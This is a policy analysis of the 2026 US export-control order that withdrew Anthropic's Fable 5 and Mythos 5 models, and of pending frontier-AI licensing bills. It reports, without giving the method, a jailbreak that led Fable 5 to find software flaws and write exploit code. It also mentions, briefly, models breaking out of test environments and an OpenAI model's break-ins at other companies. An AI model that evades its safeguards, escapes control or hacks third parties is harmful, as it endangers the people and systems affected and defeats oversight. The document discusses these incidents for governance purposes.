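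The lack of a public list of reviewed models also weakens one motive for joining. Customers who don't know which companies took part can't reward them or avoid those that refused. Officials do know, and they control government contracts and export licences, so a company's reputation with the government is a much stronger reason to join than its reputation with the public. Developers could give customers this information without waiting for the White House, by stating in each system card which agency tested the model, which version it tested and for how long.

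## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic worked with US officials to test Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before it launched the model on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department still imposed an export control on Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

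Anthropic and the government were still in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. Anthropic's contract terms restricted the military's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department applied the label in February, after Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

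The company had sued in California and Washington. Dozens of AI scientists from its competitors OpenAI and Google backed it in a letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. The NSA kept using the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and officials had urged banks to adopt it.

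### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

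The events leading to the withdrawal began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also gave warnings. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions a separate worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

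Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed official told Axios much the same, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's account that evening doesn't mention a request. The person close to the company said the administration first contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12, the day the order arrived. If that is right, Anthropic had a few hours at most to respond.

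Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a licence before it could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services could obtain the models but gave no facts to support it.

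Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the two models.

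Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic that weekend. Sacks described a much worse jailbreak, one that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

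Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that the report's findings gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a determined attacker might have used the same method on harder targets. Anthropic says the method did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

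### How the models came back

Anthropic's staff talked to officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, which Semafor puts at more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

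Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 may have come back first because officials knew who would be using it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

The main technical change was a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, either someone else in the government judged them inadequate or officials had a different reason for acting.

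Part of what Anthropic agreed to in return is public. Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Lutnick's June 30 letter:

- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help with the tests. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share intelligence about attackers before publishing it, and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The list combines new proposals with work Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained.

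Neither list includes a promise to wait for approval before releasing a model, though the "protocols" for future releases could come to require this. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 also suggests that possibility. After announcing that the controls on both models had been lifted, the company said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as only "partially reversed" in mid-July.

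Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the agreement left a "fragile truce". Relations had improved by September 2, when Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### The letter's legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and companies apply for a licence to send them to restricted destinations. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule that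 May.

An "is informed" letter is much faster. BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comments. The government had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve these letters.

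Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests this worry had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking ability. But the rule applies to specific countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

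A ban on foreigners only works if the company can tell who is foreign, and Anthropic couldn't. The government could argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada or Singapore. It would be, but the same officer could also evade a ban on all foreigners by posing as an American.

The other ground was a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The section also provides for an interagency process and public notice. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the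 "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony explains how "is informed" letters normally work, but it does not settle whether a control under this section requires more than such a letter.

The ban on foreign users inside the United States relied on a further idea, the deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague has, legally, exported them to Canada. (Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.)

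### Does answering a prompt export anything?

A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights or the source code. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the export, and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

| Possible export | Does the customer in Toronto get it? | Main difficulty |
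|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | A control would affect only staff who handle them |
| Certain answers, such as attack code | Sometimes | Most answers contain nothing controlled |
| Use of the model | Yes | BIS has long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, and Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might be needed to fix it. The control would not affect ordinary customers.

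The argument that a model's answers are exports depends on the regulations' definition of "technology", which covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify, and sending them to a foreign customer would then be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves rather than for particular answers, and never said which controlled items the answers would help anyone build. Some answers, such as a summary of a rental contract, would not help anyone build a cyberweapon.

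Rozenshtein adds that a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

BIS's own past guidance is the biggest obstacle to treating use of the model alone as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on these opinions ever since and that they were still on the BIS website at the end of June. A 2016 rule also established that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

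In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as evidence that current law doesn't cover such use. The evidence is modest, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they show how BIS itself understood the law.

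According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the government would likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect but can gain much of the original's ability. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The government could argue that if answers are enough to copy a model, selling them is much like handing over the model.

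The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that machines can run but people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. On this analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer a controlled release.

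Distillation also takes far more questions than a normal customer asks. A lawyer who asks Fable 5 a hundred questions has not copied anything useful. The argument could support limits on heavy use or checks on suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to cut off every foreign user. It would also apply to every leading American model, but the letter covered only two.

Another possible defence for Anthropic is an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, which the essay calls "a plausible out". This defence seems weaker than the argument about remote access, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

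Under the rules in force in June, an ordinary answer to an ordinary foreign customer was probably not an export, although a few specific answers might have been. Rozenshtein found the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on June 15 and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which came out after Bloomberg had published the letter, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with the model as a release of its technology.

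BIS could make future controls easier to justify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a category of the export list reserved for new technologies, with technical criteria that apply to every developer. Companies would then know which models were covered. BIS would still have to explain how a customer who never receives the model has imported it.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

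Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took these questions to federal court in Washington on June 23, before Anthropic did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the letter itself barred them from Fable 5. Its American staff lost the model only because Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone.

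Legion asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case went on. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that US sanctions law protects from government restrictions. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company could not make up for what it lost while the model was unavailable.

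Anthropic did not join the suit, and its spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. The company had already shown it was willing to sue the government, but it had good reasons to settle quickly. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion. A lawsuit could also have taken much longer than the negotiations, and federal law limits court review of export controls.

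Legion dropped its case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. The court therefore never ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export.

### Emergency measure or punishment

The emergency was arguably genuine. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Fable 5 failed, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Without its safeguards, the model could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert, and hundreds of millions of people could use it. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request to withdraw it, officials had few other ways to act that day. They also lifted the controls within three weeks, once there was a fix.

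Those who see the order as punishment point to the Pentagon dispute. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Lutnick later praised a company that had "done what we asked", which sounds more like a comment on obedience than on software security. The Brennan Center notes, however, that allies of the administration denied that the feud played any part.

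OpenAI's case weakens the punishment theory. Two weeks after the letter, officials got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. The officials seem to have been worried about hacking ability in general. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order with penalties attached after its launch. Whether that difference was fair depends largely on whether Anthropic had a real chance to act voluntarily on June 12, which the two sides still dispute.

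On the available evidence, the government's alarm was probably real, and hostility towards Anthropic may have made its response harsher. Neither explains why it used a rule about foreigners. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which would mean keeping it from Americans too. Transformer concludes that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it from everyone. If so, they may have acted in good faith and still misused the law, because export controls give the Commerce Department no general power to keep a product from American customers in the United States.

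At the July hearing, Kessler tied that power to the voluntary review. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but after that answer a developer would have to assume that refusing the review could lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

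## Why mandatory review needs Congress, and what the bills propose

The tools Kessler had in mind are powers that Congress granted for other purposes. They allow the government to stop some releases, but probably not to require every developer to wait for approval.

A president cannot make review mandatory alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so. A president who wanted to forbid the release of unreviewed AI models would face the same objection.

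### What the existing statutes reach

The Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his reporting requirement, gives the president two relevant powers. The first is to make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, which helps if the government wants to buy a model but not if it wants to delay one. The second is to demand information and reports, and to inspect a company's records, premises or property, where that helps to administer the act. "Property" might include a model on a company's servers. However, the inspection power does not let officials forbid a sale, the maximum fine for refusing an inspection is only $10,000, and most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

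Export controls let officials forbid only transfers to foreigners, and it is doubtful whether answering a customer's question counts as a transfer. The controls are even less suited to open-weight models. They generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, so they may not apply to a developer that publishes its weights.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that is the legal basis for most US sanctions, lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use the law to bar Chinese customers from using an American model, but not to stop a California company from selling the model to a hospital in Ohio. The law also exempts "informational materials", which Legion LegalTech invoked in June.

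The government can also refuse to buy untested models. That affects only companies that want federal contracts, and they can still sell the same models to everyone else.

Because the June order makes review voluntary, the administration did not have to base it on any of these powers. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. When an official phones a company and asks it to hold back a model, the public has no draft rule to comment on and courts usually have nothing to review.

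The White House has continued to work this way. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, although Congress had passed no law requiring this.

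### The major questions doctrine

Even if an old statute could be read to cover AI review, courts might reject that reading. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

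A rule that no leading AI model may reach the public without federal approval would almost certainly be a major question. Anthropic alone was valued at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. In *West Virginia*, the Court also held it against the agency that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. Opponents of imposing AI review without legislation could make the same point by citing the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* from the previous Congress, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department but never became law.

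Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One obstacle is *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. BIS could no longer expect to win in court just because its definition of an export was reasonable. Publishing weights may also raise free-speech objections that selling access to a closed model does not.

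The best case for acting without Congress combines two statutes. The government would use the Defense Production Act to inspect models, on the theory that leading AI developers are now part of the country's defence industry. It would then use the Export Control Reform Act to require a licence before any foreigner could use a model above a published capability threshold, and refuse the licence until the model passed its tests. Few developers could afford to sell only to customers whose nationality they had checked, so most would in effect need the export licence before releasing such a model.

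This plan has some legal support. The 2018 act expressly mentions emerging technologies essential to national security, so the government could argue that Congress authorised controls on AI clearly enough. Courts tend to defer more to presidents on security matters, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security and foreign policy. Limits on court review of export controls would also make the plan hard to challenge.

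But in February 2026 the Supreme Court read an emergency law narrowly, even in foreign trade. It ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Only three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Their reasoning is worse for the two-statute plan because Kavanaugh's exception for national security would not address it.

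The plan's legal basis is therefore fairly strong for testing but weak for approval. A court could accept that officials may inspect a model and keep it from a foreign army, but still reject the use of an export law to decide what Americans may buy. Congress can regulate domestic sales because the Constitution gives it power over interstate as well as foreign commerce. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* accordingly proposes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

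The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It does not rule out that the action against Anthropic was legitimate, but it argues that no president should hold such a power without limits set by Congress.

### The bills in December 2026

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Entries marked "July" come from the first version of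 the FRONTIER Act and may have changed since.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models caught** | Advanced models; threshold not established | Frontier models, with more duties for the largest developers (July) | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
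| **Who reviews** | Independent organisations test, government approves | Licensed independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Department of Energy |
| **Timing** | Not established | 180 days to write the main rules (July) | Most duties start after 18 months | Programme starts within 90 days |
| **When government can block** | Whenever it has not approved the model | Imminent catastrophic risk (July) | Unacceptable danger | When the developer has not taken part in testing |
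| **Penalty** | Not established | Not established | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties | At least $1 million a day |
| **Appeal** | Not established | Not established | "Due process" promised | Not established |
| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive | Not established |
| **Status** | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Revised text released in November | Discussion draft | No vote since 2025 |

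Only the SAFE AI Act draft has sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more members, from both parties, and a referral to two House committees. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act as part of what his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls a "major AI safety package".

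Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over Congress that month, which improves the chances of a hearing. But Trump stays in office until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Signing the MONITOR Act would be hard to reconcile with his June order, which disclaimed any licensing requirement.

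In July, Representative Ted Lieu also proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senators told reporters at the time that none of the legislation was moving (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

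### Which models, and whose testers

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same public numerical threshold as Biden's order, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Its veto is weaker than its reputation suggests, because it forbids developers to release a covered model without taking part in the Energy Department's programme but sets no standard the model must meet. The bill leaves the design of a permanent system, which could include licensing, to a later plan that the department must send to Congress.

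The three newer proposals differ most over who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone inside or outside the company uses them. This would cover unreleased models like the OpenAI model involved in the July break-ins. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also allowed emergency orders against models in internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release. If release is its only trigger, the Act would miss internal use, as the June order does.

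The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts leave the testing to private organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a licensed organisation would judge whether a "very large frontier developer" had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk, and an auditor would then certify that each "large" developer was following its own published plan. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this arrangement because the law would not fix technical standards that soon go out of date, and because private specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department. However, a company can follow its own plan and still release something dangerous if the plan was too weak.

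The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations rejected standards that AI companies write for themselves in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft has them, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

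It also goes well beyond testing finished models. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight in AI research. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research, in which models design and train their successors. Such limits would be far more intrusive than a 30-day review because they would govern a company's internal research before it has anything to sell.

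### Deadlines

A compulsory review needs a rule for what happens when the reviewers run out of time. The law can let the developer release the model anyway, or it can block release until the reviewers finish, which gives a slow or hostile agency great power over the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's proposal that would allow release. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model beforehand, but it could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's staffing would limit how effective such a review could be.

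The same is true of a law that blocks the model by default, except that understaffing would then hurt companies rather than the public. An office with two qualified teams and six models waiting would either approve some with little testing or hold them for months.

The bills would also take time to go into effect. The July version of FRONTIER gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, including those for company safety plans and for licensing private testers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would apply only 18 months after enactment. If it became law on March 1, 2027, those provisions would take effect in September 2028.

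Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks gives an idea of how big. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, then over 18 months it would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14.

The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but at first it would have to decide whether to do so without resident evaluators to tell it what a model can do.

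### The standard for refusal

Anthropic has offered lawmakers the most precise standard for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's description of a confidential draft, which the company has confirmed. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

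Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high bar for withdrawing models after what happened in June. Under such a bar, the jailbreak Amazon found would not have been nearly enough to justify withdrawing Fable 5, judging by the evidence Anthropic has published. Officials who believed they had evidence of something worse would have had to produce it.

The figures are less exact than they look, because the published description gives no minimum probability. If testers estimate a 2% chance that criminals will use a model to cause $10 billion of damage, the possible damage is ten times the limit, but the expected damage is only $200 million (0.02 × $10 billion). A lawyer could argue for using either figure. The word "imminent" is also hard to apply, because testers can show that a model is able to break into a hardened network but usually can't show that somebody is about to use it that way.

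A vaguer standard, such as "unacceptable danger", lets officials act on uncertain evidence, but it also makes their decisions harder for a developer to predict or contest. The FRONTIER Act's standard, "imminent catastrophic risk", is closer to Anthropic's version and would leave the release decision with the company for most models.

### Penalties, liability and appeals

A fine deters a company only if paying it costs more than obeying. An earlier draft of FRONTIER, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If each day of delay cost a developer $5 million in sales, a hypothetical figure, launching about five hours early would recover that fine. A developer that skipped a 30-day delay would owe $30 million at the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million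 a day, but would gain $150 million in sales. Congress would have to set much higher fines or rely on court orders to stop a release.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed damages from OpenAI for the July break-in. Unlike a fixed fine, liability rises with the harm, and it still applies after a model has passed its tests. It is less useful against a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the developer is worth.

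In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of SAFE promise "strong government oversight and due process." That would matter most for the emergency orders. If a court took six months to hear an appeal against such an order, the appeal would be of little help to a company that replaces its leading model every three months.

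### State laws and the politics of the bills

The bills' treatment of state law changed more than anything else in 2026. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the bill, said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the loss of state safeguards and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. LawAI, a legal research institute, had made a similar complaint about the earlier draft. It opposed that text but thought a version with narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

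By December, all three leading proposals let stronger state laws stand, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' text would still override some state laws, so such a provision could return as a condition of Republican votes. Developers reasonably object to the cost of complying with several sets of rules, but their case is weaker while the federal rules do not exist, because a state that gave up its own law would get nothing in exchange.

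The sponsors' main argument is that companies should not supervise themselves. Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, more mildly, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring all developers to accept them. A legal requirement would address a weakness of voluntary review, which is likely to attract the careful companies first.

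Industry critics of the June draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for developers' data. Those objections apply more strongly to resident government evaluators. The MONITOR Act in particular faces the argument that Sacks made against the voluntary review in May, that a licence gives officials power over every launch. Schiff's supporters can reply that officials already have that power. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is doing now.

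### One model under the MONITOR Act and the June order

Suppose the MONITOR Act is in force, its regulator is fully staffed, and a developer called Larkspur finishes a closed model, Osprey, that is very good at hacking. Larkspur wants to release Osprey to 20 partners on June 1 and to the public on June 15.

The review begins on May 2. Under the June order, Larkspur can ask whether Osprey is a covered model and offer the government 30 days of access, or do neither. The MONITOR Act would make it unlawful to release Osprey without approval if the model met the legal definition. An independent organisation would test it, instead of a team that works with the NSA's classified benchmark.

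On May 20, the testers find a serious jailbreak that lets an ordinary customer use Osprey to break into company networks. Under the order, officials can tell Larkspur and ask for a repair, but no rule makes the company wait for one. If it refuses, officials need another power, and would most likely send a letter like the one Anthropic received, with the same legal problems. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator can withhold approval without having to present the problem as one about exports, and Larkspur has to repair the safeguards and have them tested again.

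On June 1, the tests are unfinished, but the order's 30 days are over, so Larkspur may give Osprey to its partners. Under the MONITOR Act, Larkspur would have to wait for a decision, unless the final text treats the lack of one as approval. If the decision took 90 days instead of 30, it would come on July 31. The extra 60 days would cost Larkspur $300 million, using an invented figure of $5 million a day.

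A licensing law has to settle whether giving the model to the 20 partners counts as a release. If it does, hospitals and banks can't use the model to repair their systems until the regulator approves it. If it doesn't, Larkspur could call 2,000 customers "partners" and sell them access without approval.

Larkspur's model Osprey passes review on June 15 and goes on sale. Under the order, the company gets no certificate, and the Commerce Department could still restrict the model the next day. Approval under the MONITOR Act would give Larkspur a better argument against a sudden withdrawal, but it would not cancel the government's export powers unless Congress said so.

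In late August, Larkspur has a better version. The interval is realistic, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks. Under the order, Larkspur can choose whether to offer the new version for testing. Under a licensing law, the outcome depends on whether an update counts as a new model. If it does, Larkspur has to wait for approval again several times a year. If it does not, the regulator has approved a model that most customers no longer use.

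## How compulsory review works where it already exists

A law that made AI review compulsory would have to specify what happens when the reviewers are late and whether an updated model needs a new review. The European Union and China have partly answered these questions for AI. American regulators settled similar questions long ago for new drugs and for foreign takeovers, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews.

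| System | Trigger | Clock | If the reviewer is silent | Power to stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | None before release | Release is lawful | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU Court of Justice |
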